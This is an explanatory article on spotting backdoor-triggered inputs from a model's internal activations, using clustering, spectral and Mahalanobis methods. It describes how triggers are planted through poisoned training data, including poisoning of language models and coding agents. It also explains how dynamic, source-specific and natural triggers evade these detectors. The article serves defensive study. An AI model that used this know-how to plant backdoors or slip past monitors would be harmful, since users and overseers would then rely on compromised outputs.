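# Detecting poisoned inputs at inference time from a model's internal activations

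## What is a backdoored model, and what does an activation-based detector do?

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a particular pattern or feature, called the trigger. Ordinary test examples don't contain the trigger, so testing the model on them usually reveals nothing wrong. One defence is to monitor a model that may be backdoored while it is in use. For each input, an activation-based detector compares the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, with those from inputs known to be clean, and flags the input if they differ too much.

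Backdoors often enter through the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes them as poisoning attacks, which target a model's training stage. Most research concerns image classifiers, but language models are vulnerable too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, describe how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Documented attacks outside the laboratory are rarer. NIST lists poisoning incidents such as the corruption of Microsoft's Tay chatbot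 in 2016 and mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, but it doesn't describe a hidden trigger in any of them.

### From a sticker to a wrong answer

The standard example is a traffic-sign classifier. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 images of US road signs, which their network had to sort into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a trigger (a small picture about the size of a Post-it note) near the bottom of each sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". The altered copies are poisoned training samples, and "speed limit" is the target class, the class the attacker wants the network to assign to inputs containing the trigger. They then trained the network on the original and altered images together. Because the trigger very reliably predicted the label "speed limit", the network learned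 to use it.

On clean images, the network with a yellow square as its trigger averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned data. It classified stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time. Two other triggers, a bomb sticker and a flower sticker, worked slightly more often, at 94.2% and 93.7%. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The photograph, which was not in the training set, is an example of a triggered input given to the model after training.

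### Layers, activations and channels

A neural network computes its answer in stages, called layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights fixed during training, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_0$ is the input and $a_i$ holds the activations of layer $i$, the list of numbers that the layer produces for that input. The activations change with the input, but the weights $w_i$ and constants $b_i$ do not.

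Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers, whose activations form a stack of grids called channels. Each channel holds the responses of one small filter at every position in the image. A filter might respond to an edge or a patch of colour, and its channel then has high values wherever that feature occurs. The last convolutional layer of the sign classifier has 256 channels. The layers after it produce plain lists of activations, and the final layer computes a probability for each class from the last of these lists, which has 4,096 numbers.

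The last layer before this final step is the penultimate layer, and papers often call its activations the input's "representation". *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) writes the whole classifier as $F(x) = \text{Softmax}(L(R(x)))$, where $R(x)$ is the penultimate activations, $L$ is the final layer and Softmax is the function that turns its outputs into probabilities. A triggered stop sign must produce an $R(x)$ that the final layer classifies as "speed limit", but many different values of $R(x)$ lead to that label. The triggered sign's value need not be one that a real speed-limit sign would produce, and a detector can look for that difference.

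Gu and colleagues saw such a difference directly. In a version of their attack that made the model assign signs with a sticker to random wrong classes, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present, and it didn't affect the others. A defender who knew which neurons to watch could have caught every use of the sticker, but defenders don't know this, and later attackers have made the effect less conspicuous.

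### Universal, source-specific and dynamic triggers

A universal trigger is one fixed pattern that works on any input. Attackers get this kind almost by default. On GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign images in 43 classes, Tang and colleagues used attack images from only one class, amounting to 0.5% of the training set, and the model still put more than half of all images carrying the trigger in the target class. When they stamped the trigger on random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the model put at least 98.7% of them in the target class, which shows that its answer depended largely on the trigger alone. Universal triggers are the easy case for a detector because the trigger is the same every time and has to leave a signal strong enough to override the rest of the picture.

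A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from one or a few original classes. Tang and colleagues made one by adding "cover" images to the training set, which were signs from other classes that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. To fit this data, the model had to learn a rule that combined the trigger with the image's content. With attack images making up 2% of the training data and cover images 0.1%, the trigger flipped the model's prediction on 97% of images from the source class and only 12.1% of images from other classes. A triggered input's activations now depend partly on the same features the model uses for ordinary signs, so they look more like clean ones. The detector therefore loses much of the signal produced when a trigger overrides the image's content, though the trigger pattern still repeats across inputs.

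A dynamic trigger changes from input to input, so poisoned inputs don't share a fixed pattern. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a generator network to produce a separate pattern for each image. During training, they sometimes gave an image its own pattern and the target label, and sometimes another image's pattern and the correct label, so that each pattern would work only on its own image. The training objective also penalised the generator for producing similar patterns for different images. On GTSRB, the attack succeeded 99.84% of the time, and the model correctly classified 96.80% of images carrying another image's pattern.

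This defeats any defence that looks for a reusable pattern. STRIP, a detector that uses only the model's outputs, blends an input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In tests on GTSRB in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022), it caught 86.7% of inputs with universal triggers but 23.0% of those with dynamic ones. Dynamic triggers are also harder to detect inside the network because, Ma and colleagues argue, the disturbance spreads over many neurons and no single neuron reveals it.

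The order of difficulty is only rough, because an attacker can combine source-specificity, which limits where a trigger works, with dynamism, which varies what it looks like. Triggers that are harder to detect can also require more control over training. Tang and colleagues needed only to contribute training data, whereas Nguyen and Tran assume an attacker who runs the entire training process and hands over the finished model.

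### What the defender can see and does not know

Detectors in this field share fairly standard assumptions, which Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) spell out in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*. The defender can read the output of every layer but has no control over how the model was trained. The defender also has a small reference set of trusted, clean examples that show what normal activations look like. The size of this set varies considerably. Tang and colleagues tried between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set, Ma and colleagues mostly used 30 images per class, and Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, ask for at least two per class. The defender does not know the trigger, the type of attack, or whether the model has a backdoor. In live use, inputs arrive one at a time, and the defender must judge each one before the next arrives.

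Poisoned samples are easier to detect for someone who holds the training data, because the samples are all there together and can form a visible group. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) describe the usual method in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, looks at the activations of all the samples that share a label, and, if they fall into two clusters, throws out the suspicious one. A company that has downloaded a finished model normally has no training set to search, and it can't use clustering to detect a single odd input on its own.

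Another approach is to test the model as a whole before deployment. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest pattern that would push every clean image into a given class, and treats a class with an abnormally small pattern as the likely target. The method in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) feeds random noise into the model's final layers instead of using images. These methods can keep a backdoored model out of service, but they can't tell an operator which inputs are attacks, since clean inputs also go to the target class. Input-level detection, which Le and colleagues compare to a firewall, screens inputs while the suspect model stays in service.

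### The common procedure

Details differ, sometimes a lot, but most activation-based detectors for classifiers follow four steps.

1. Run the clean reference set through the model and record the activations $h(x)$ at one or more layers.
2. For each class $c$, summarise the recorded activations in some statistic $S_c$. The simplest would be an average and a measure of spread.
3. When a new input $x$ arrives, let the model predict a class $\hat{y}$, then compute an anomaly score $s(x)$ that measures how badly $h(x)$ fits $S_{\hat{y}}$, the summary for that class.
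4. Flag the input if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

Step 3 uses the class the model predicted because the detector doesn't have the true label. When the model classifies the stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign, the detector checks whether the activations would be normal for a speed-limit sign. Suppose clean speed-limit signs give one neuron values around 2.0, typically within 0.5 either way, and the new input gives 6.0, a difference of eight times the usual deviation. A real detector combines thousands of such comparisons. It can succeed only where triggered and clean inputs with the same label occupy different regions of activation space, an assumption known as latent separability.

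Setting the threshold $\tau$ requires only clean data. Ma and colleagues repeatedly hold back part of the reference set, compute the class statistics from the rest and score the held-back examples. They can then set $\tau$ so that, say, 95% of clean scores fall below it. The same idea applies to models that do not sort inputs into classes. For image-text models, *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) summarises how activations change from layer to layer and calibrates its threshold on separate clean data, but it treats low scores as anomalies instead of high ones.

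Setting the threshold this way lets the defender choose roughly how many false alarms to accept, but they cannot know in advance how many attacks the detector will catch, because that depends on a trigger they haven't seen. Even on a model with no backdoor, the detector will raise false alarms at about the chosen rate.

### How the tests measure success

Suppose a detector checks 100 triggered inputs and 900 clean ones, and flags 90 of the triggered inputs and 45 of the clean ones. Its true positive rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of triggered inputs it flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Its precision is the share of flagged inputs that are triggered, here 90 out of 135, or 67%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one figure, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.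 Here it is 77%.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common attacks are. If a detector catches 90% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, then among 10 triggered inputs and 10,000 clean ones it will catch 9 and raise 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be right. With equal numbers of each, its precision rises to 95%. Ma and colleagues tested their one-at-a-time detectors on 4,000 inputs, half of them triggered, which is a reasonable way to compare methods but gives little indication of the precision an operator would see if attacks were rare.

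Another of their results shows how far these measures can diverge. They ran Neural Cleanse on 43 backdoored models with 43 classes each, so there were 43 target classes to find among 1,849. It flagged 86 classes, of which 8 were targets. Recall was therefore 18.6%, precision 9.3% and F1 12.4%, but the false positive rate works out to only about 4%, because the 78 wrong flags are divided by 1,806 non-target classes.

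A source-specific trigger might be a sticker that works only on stop signs. The model still correctly classifies a warning sign with the sticker on it. Mo and colleagues count such inputs as benign, so flagging one is a false positive.

All of these figures depend on the chosen threshold, whereas AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If two triggered inputs score 9 and 4 and three clean ones score 5, 3 and 1, the triggered input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but it includes thresholds no one would use, such as those that flag half of all clean traffic. Two detectors with the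 same AUROC can therefore catch very different shares of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

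## Why does a triggered input look unusual inside the model?

Qi and colleagues give an exact form of latent separability, the assumption behind activation-based detectors, for a model trained in the ordinary way on a poisoned dataset. For each class $c$, collect the penultimate activations of every training sample with that label, poisoned or clean:

$$H^c = \{ f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i) \mid \tilde{y}_i = c \}$$

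Here $f_\theta$ is the network without its final layer, $\tilde{x}_i$ is a training sample after any changes by the attacker, and $\tilde{y}_i$ is its label. The assumption is that the poisoned and clean samples in the target class form separate clusters, while each other class forms a single cluster. This pattern has been observed, but the training procedure doesn't guarantee it.

### Two explanations

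Qi and colleagues offer two explanations, which they regard as heuristic and complementary. One is that the trigger dominates the other features. To move a triggered stop sign out of the stop-sign class, the network has to override everything else in the picture, so it learns an extremely strong response to the trigger, which pushes triggered inputs away from clean ones. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) similarly reason in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training favours activations that amplify the trigger, because the trigger alone predicts the label so well.

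The other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut, a separate rule that maps the trigger to the target class without using the image's content. The network has in effect learned two almost unrelated tasks, so there is little reason to expect their activations to be similar.

The existing evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Tang and colleagues' trigger worked on random pictures, which could be due to an overwhelming signal or a rule that ignores content. They also found that triggered images from two different source classes overlapped heavily in activation space, as expected if the network had learned a shortcut. But in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) plotted poisoned handwritten digits and found them close to clean digits from their original classes. They argue that the network recognises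 the source class and the trigger together, so it gives a poisoned image the same label as a clean image of the target class, but for a different reason.

Qi and colleagues don't tie either explanation to particular layers, though each suggests a pattern. If the network amplifies the trigger to override other features, the difference should grow with depth and peak near the end. If it uses a shortcut, the difference should appear at the first layer that can recognise the trigger, which would be early for a coloured square and later for a subtle distortion of the whole image. The difference might then shrink again, because clean and triggered inputs have to end up with the same label.

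### The first uses: cleaning a training set

Researchers first exploited the effect to remove poisoned samples from training data. Tran and colleagues' method, Spectral Signatures, takes one class at a time and finds the direction $v$ along which its activations vary most. It then scores each sample by its squared distance from the class average $\hat{R}$ along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \left( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \right)^2$$

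The defender deletes the highest-scoring samples and retrains the model. If a class contains two groups that lie far apart, most of its variation runs along the line between them, so $v$ roughly points from one group to the other.

Tran and colleagues also prove that the scores reliably separate poisoned samples from clean ones if the two groups' averages are far enough apart. When poisoned samples make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class and neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, a squared distance of at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$ is enough. That is a distance of about $11\sigma$ if 5% of the class is poisoned and about $24\sigma$ if 1% is. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary and the method can succeed at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a filter of this kind struggles when poisoned samples are scarce.

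The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. Adding poisoned aeroplanes to the bird class raised the largest singular value, a measure of variation along $v$, from 1,194 to 1,613. The same calculation on raw pixels found too weak a signal, but the filter worked on many of the later layers, which fits the idea of amplification. The overall size of the activations overlapped considerably between clean and poisoned images, so the direction of the change matters and the trigger doesn't simply make all the numbers bigger.

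Activation Clustering, a method from Chen and colleagues, reduces the last hidden layer's activations to ten numbers per sample, then uses the k-means clustering algorithm to divide each class into two groups. K-means always produces two groups, so the defender must decide whether the split indicates poisoning. Clean classes usually split into groups of similar size, and the most uneven split was 70/30. A poisoned class produced a small group that contained nearly all the poisoned samples. With 10% of the MNIST handwritten digits poisoned, the clustering was 99.97% accurate, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. It also worked perfectly on film reviews where the trigger was an odd signature at the end of the text.

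Source-specific triggers were harder. Tang and colleagues responded with SCAn, which appeared as a preprint in 2019 and at a conference in 2021. It treats an input's activations as the sum of two parts:

$$R(x) = \mu_t + \epsilon$$

All members of class $t$ share the identity $\mu_t$, and the variation $\epsilon$ covers things like lighting and viewing angle. SCAn assumes that $\epsilon$ follows the same distribution in every class, so it can estimate that distribution from clean images of all classes together. It then runs a likelihood-ratio test on each class to compare how well one identity and two identities explain the activations. The test adds up differences between squared Mahalanobis distances, which the next section covers.

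The shared model of variation helped a great deal against source-specific triggers. On GTSRB, with thresholds set to catch 95% of target classes, neither method had false positives against universal triggers. Against source-specific triggers, Activation Clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of the clean classes, while SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15%. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a more recent training-set filter that still splits the target class into two clusters to separate poisoned samples from clean ones.

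### What changes with a single input

All three methods look for a second group within a class, which a single input can't form. A detector that checks inputs one at a time therefore needs each triggered input to fall outside the normal range by itself. This differs from latent separability because triggered inputs don't have to resemble one another.

Clean and triggered inputs can have different average activations and still overlap too much to separate reliably. Suppose that, along some direction, clean inputs average 0 and triggered inputs average 2, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold that lets through 95% of clean inputs will also let through about 36% of triggered ones.

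SCAn's version for live use keeps the group test. It adds each new image to the stored examples of its predicted class, repeats the test, and flags the image if the class looks mixed and the image falls in the subgroup with fewer clean examples. Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 attack images before it can reliably detect more, by which time an attacker who needs to fool the model only once would already have succeeded. After that point, it caught 95% of inputs with source-specific triggers on GTSRB, with a false positive rate of 0.32%.

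### Which attacks produce separate clusters?

Qi and colleagues checked six existing attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 150 poisoned training samples. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and approaches 1 when they are compact and far apart. They also ran four filters, including SPECTRE, a 2021 refinement of Spectral Signatures that uses a more robust estimate of how clean activations vary. The last four columns show the share of poisoned samples that each filter removed.

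| Attack | Trigger | Silhouette score | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small fixed patch | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Dynamic | Visible pattern, different for each image | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | Trigger on images that keep their correct labels | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
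| ISSBA | Invisible pattern, different for each image | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0.0% | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| TaCT | Source-specific trigger | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Blend | Picture mixed faintly into the whole image | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% |

All six attacks produced visible separation, and SPECTRE removed nearly all the poisoned samples and only 0.2% of the clean ones. But Activation Clustering removed nothing under ISSBA, even though the clusters were fairly distinct, so a method can miss a difference that exists. In Tang and colleagues' plots, samples poisoned by TaCT, their own source-specific attack, had looked thoroughly mixed with clean data. Qi and colleagues found that the two still separate when training includes the usual random alterations of images.

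These results cover only training samples and attacks that don't try to remove the separation, though some later attacks do. Even within these limits, there are exceptions. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Spectral Signatures detected no poisoned images for most class pairs. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) reports an attack on speech language models whose poisoned samples formed no apparent cluster. Reports on very small triggers conflict. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as an example of poor separation, but Tran and colleagues' tests on the same dataset included single-pixel triggers that left a clear spectral signature.

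### Where in the network the difference appears

Activation Clustering and SCAn both use activations from near the end of the network. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) tested whether those are the best layers to use. At each layer, they averaged the activations of clean target-class images and measured the cosine similarity between this average and each new input's activations. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

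In the second half of the network, clean images started to move towards the average before triggered ones did. The gap widened, peaked at what Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer, then closed as the trigger took effect and the triggered images caught up. The widening with depth fits the dominance explanation, while the later narrowing better fits a shortcut. For BadNets on GTSRB, clean and triggered images had become similar by the last layer before classification. In the researchers' tests, Activation Clustering caught 99.5% of BadNets inputs on CIFAR-10 but only 0.3% on GTSRB.

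Their own detector judges one input at a time. It uses clean data to find the layer where images move most sharply towards their class average. It then adds up an input's similarity at that layer and the two before it, and flags the input if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean mean. Across six attacks, it caught an average of 98.1% of triggered inputs on CIFAR-10, with 1.3% false positives. On GTSRB, it caught all of them, with 5.9% false positives.

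Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, asked a related question: does a trigger change the activations of different images in the same way? They took 100 images with and without the trigger and computed the shift it caused in each one at layer $\ell$:

$$b_{i,\ell} = h_\ell(x_i^{\text{triggered}}) - h_\ell(x_i^{\text{clean}})$$

They averaged these shifts into one direction, subtracted it from the activations of triggered images, and ran the rest of the network on the result. If every image had shifted differently, subtracting the average would have recovered little accuracy. They did this at five positions in the network, for seven attacks on each of three combinations of dataset and network. In all 21 cases, subtracting the direction at one or more of these positions brought accuracy on triggered images to within 14 percentage points of accuracy on clean ones, and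 in 10 cases to within one point.

The best position for subtracting a trigger's direction varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network, subtracting the direction for a blended trigger restored 93.0% accuracy after the first convolutional layer but only 50.6% after the last block of layers. For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, accuracy was 13.3% at the first position and 89.7% at the third. Nguyen and Tran's dynamic trigger looks different on every image but produces much the same shift deep in the network, and subtracting its direction gave at most 22.4% at the first four positions and 88.1% at the last.

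Ahlers and colleagues write that the relevant layers depend on the attack, the model and the dataset. The attack matters most in their results. For five of the seven attacks, the best position was the same in all three combinations of model and dataset, and for the other two it moved by only one position. The dataset also had some influence. For an attack called Bpp on the same network, repair at the second position restored 82.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 13.7% on GTSRB.

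*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The study computed the same kind of average shift for 33 backdoored models. Adding this shift to the activations of clean images made the models assign an average of 93.7% of those images to the target class. Removing the shift's direction from the models' weights cut the attacks' success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. The direction therefore plays a causal part in the backdoor. Here too, the layers where it emerged varied by attack but were similar across datasets.

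Neither result shows that a detector could find the shift, because both teams used the trigger to compute it. FIRE also relies on another detector to flag the inputs it repairs. Even a consistent shift can be hard to detect. A fixed patch changes the pixels in much the same way on every image, but Tran and colleagues couldn't detect their triggers in raw pixels because the images varied so much. A detector needs a layer where the shift is large compared with ordinary variation, which may not be the best layer for undoing it. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that repair works best at the earliest layer that encodes the trigger as a stable shift, before the network discards details of the image.

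### A rare but innocent input

If the reference set contains no snowy signs, a speed-limit sign half covered in snow may produce activations far from the clean average even without a trigger. An anomaly score measures that distance regardless of its cause.

Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it, to see whether Activation Clustering would divide the class by digit rather than by whether samples were poisoned. They did the same with a class of warning signs that ranged from pedestrian crossings to dips in the road. In every test, the method separated poisoned from clean samples with at least 99.9% accuracy. They attribute this to the network having to distinguish the source class from the target class during training, but never having to learn the differences within a class.

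That is reassuring about variety that was common in training, but it is weaker evidence about a single strange input, which the network has had little chance to learn to treat like the rest of its class. Jebreel and colleagues' false positives suggest that this is a real problem. If their similarity totals followed a bell curve, about 0.6% of clean inputs would fall more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, but on GTSRB the detector flagged 5.9%. Some of the excess may come from estimating the mean and spread from a small reference set. Those clean images also came from the same dataset as the reference set, and images from a camera in unfamiliar weather would probably trigger more false alarms.

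### A trigger that is a natural feature

An attack can also look normal. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The labels were still correct and the pictures were fairly realistic, but adding a hat to a picture of something else made the trained model more likely to answer "cat".

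An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make an ordinary model classify the picture as a tennis ball. Adding deer antlers to CIFAR-10 images has a similar effect. The researchers conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from any other feature that predicts a label. Latent separability is one such assumption, and it is especially doubtful for natural triggers. The clean reference images for "tennis ball" all contain tennis balls, so the feature that causes the error is also one that the detector has learned to treat as normal for that class.

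*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested Activation Clustering on triggers that existed in models nobody had poisoned. The silhouette scores for sets that included triggered images overlapped with those for entirely clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define a feature's strength as how much adding one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on examples that have it. To illustrate the definition, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. Their practical algorithm approximates feature strength with less computation, but it still needs the training data.

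## How does Mahalanobis scoring work?

The obvious way to measure how unusual an input's activations are is to take their straight-line distance from the clean average. But some activations vary much more than others, and many rise and fall together, so the same distance can be ordinary in one direction and very strange in another. The Mahalanobis distance, which dates from 1936, takes this into account. For activations $h(x)$, a clean mean $m$ and a clean covariance matrix $S$, its square is

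$$D^2(x) = (h(x) - m)^\top S^{-1} (h(x) - m)$$

The covariance matrix lists how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. With only one activation, the score is the square of its distance from the mean in standard deviations, so an activation eight standard deviations from its mean scores 64.

Now take two neurons whose clean activations have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Then

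$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An input with activations (2, 2) scores (4 + 4 − 7.2)/0.19, or about 4.2. An input with activations (1, −1) scores (1 + 1 + 1.8)/0.19 = 20, although it is half as far from the mean in straight-line distance. It scores higher because it moves the two neurons in opposite directions, while clean inputs nearly always move them in the same direction. If the clean activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve), about 12% of clean inputs score above 4.2 and about one in 22,000 scores above 20. A trigger can therefore stand out without producing large activations, as long as it produces a combination that clean inputs rarely produce.

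### From unfamiliar images to triggered ones

The use of this distance on network activations goes back to *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018), which aimed to detect two other kinds of abnormal input. Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network that sorts animals and vehicles. Adversarial inputs are ordinary images with small changes that an attacker has computed to cause an error, and they work even on models with no backdoor.

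Lee and colleagues compute a mean $m_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes:

$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} (h(x_i) - m_c)(h(x_i) - m_c)^\top$$

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* scores an input by the squared Mahalanobis distance from its activations to the nearest class mean. The paper justifies the Gaussian model by noting that, if every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the form that a network's softmax layer computes. A network can have a softmax layer without its activations being Gaussian, and the paper says only that they "might" be. It also reports that assigning each image to the nearest class by this distance was about as accurate as the network's own classification.

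In one test, a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 received images of house numbers, and the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary test images. The distance at the last layer detected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for a detector that used the network's confidence. Adding distances from earlier layers raised this to 91.5%. Also adjusting each image slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it raised detection to 96.4%.

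Lee and colleagues tuned the weight of each layer on a validation set that included abnormal images of the kind they wanted to detect. A backdoor defender can't copy this step because they have no triggered inputs to tune on. When Lee and colleagues tuned on adversarial images instead, detection of the house numbers fell from 96.4% to 75.8%.

The score also depends on which class the distance is measured to. A stop sign with a source-specific trigger may have activations that are still close to those of clean stop signs. Its distance to the nearest class would then be small, and only its distance to the class the model predicted, "speed limit", would reveal the trigger.

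### Too many numbers to estimate

The covariance matrix for a layer with $d$ activations has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, or 131,328 when $d = 512$. If it is estimated from thirty clean images of one class, their activations vary around the mean in at most 29 directions. The estimated variance is zero in at least 483 directions, so the matrix has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

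Having more examples than activations makes the covariance invertible, but the distances can still have a large error. Suppose the defender estimates the mean and covariance of 512 Gaussian activations from 1,000 examples. The average squared distance will be about 512 for those examples but about 1,050 for new clean inputs. This happens because the estimated covariance understates the variance in some directions by chance, and inverting it magnifies the error.

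When each class has too few examples to estimate its own covariance matrix, the classes can share one, as in Lee and colleagues' method. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives this shortage as the reason for sharing. With 30 images for each of the 43 classes in GTSRB, the pooled deviations from the class means can span up to 1,247 directions, enough for 512 activations. The same number of images per class would give at most 290 directions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which is too few. Sharing also assumes, as SCAn does, that every class varies in the same way. Tang and colleagues restrict SCAn to tasks where they consider this plausible, such as recognising faces or traffic signs.

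Shrinkage changes the matrix itself. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, replace $S$ with

$$M_\beta = (1-\beta)S + \beta\,\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}(S)/d$ is the average variance of the activations, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of shrinkage. The formula pulls the variance in every direction towards the average, so no variance is zero and the inverse always exists. At $\beta = 1$, the Mahalanobis distance equals the straight-line distance, up to a constant factor.

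Shrinkage can erase the difference that the detector needs. In the two-neuron example, $\beta = 0.5$ changes the score of (2, 2) from 4.2 to 5.5 and the score of (1, −1) from 20 to 3.6, so (1, −1), the more unusual input, now looks more normal than (2, 2). The defender accepts this risk because a very small variance estimated from few examples may be due to chance.

Mahalanobis scores can also become unreliable when activation vectors vary greatly in length. If activations follow a Gaussian model and each vector contains many of them, vectors from the same class should all have nearly the same length. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that lengths varied far more than this within and between classes in several strong ImageNet models. Long vectors received high anomaly scores whether or not the image was abnormal, and short ones, including those from plain black images, tended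 to pass as normal. To correct this, they divide each vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and score.

They tested this on 44 ImageNet models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images. The average share of out-of-distribution images wrongly accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three models showed no improvement, two of which already had well-behaved lengths. An older variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. With that variant, the average was 41.8%. None of these tests involved backdoors. Normalising would hide a trigger that mainly lengthened the vector, but Tran and colleagues found that length separates clean and poisoned images poorly, which suggests that little would be lost.

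Combining layers can help when no single layer is reliable. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a defence for language models, uses only clean data to select the three layers where the clean classes separate best. It computes a distance at each layer with a shrunk covariance, then takes the mean or maximum. The weak point is the assumption that a layer that separates clean classes well also exposes triggers well. Jebreel and colleagues found that a triggered input can come to resemble its target class by the last layers, where clean classes are usually easiest to tell apart.

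### Setting a threshold by rank

Because estimation errors can double the scores of clean inputs, the defender can't read a threshold off a Gaussian table. The alternative is to rank the new score among those of clean examples that played no part in estimating the mean and covariance. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse this procedure for any anomaly score. With $n$ held-out clean scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and high scores counting as anomalous, the conformal p-value of a new input is

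$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

The detector flags the input if $p(x)$ is at most the chosen limit. With 99 clean scores and a limit of 5%, it flags an input only if at most four of the clean scores are as large as the input's own. A clean input's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and being flagged. This holds no matter how well the score separates poisoned inputs from clean ones.

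The number of held-out examples limits how strict the detector can be. With 30, the p-value is never below 1/31, or 3.2%, so a detector that flags only p-values below 1% would never flag anything. The held-out examples have to be separate from those used to estimate the mean and covariance. With 512 activations and 1,000 estimation examples, reusing those examples to compute p-values would make most new clean inputs look abnormal.

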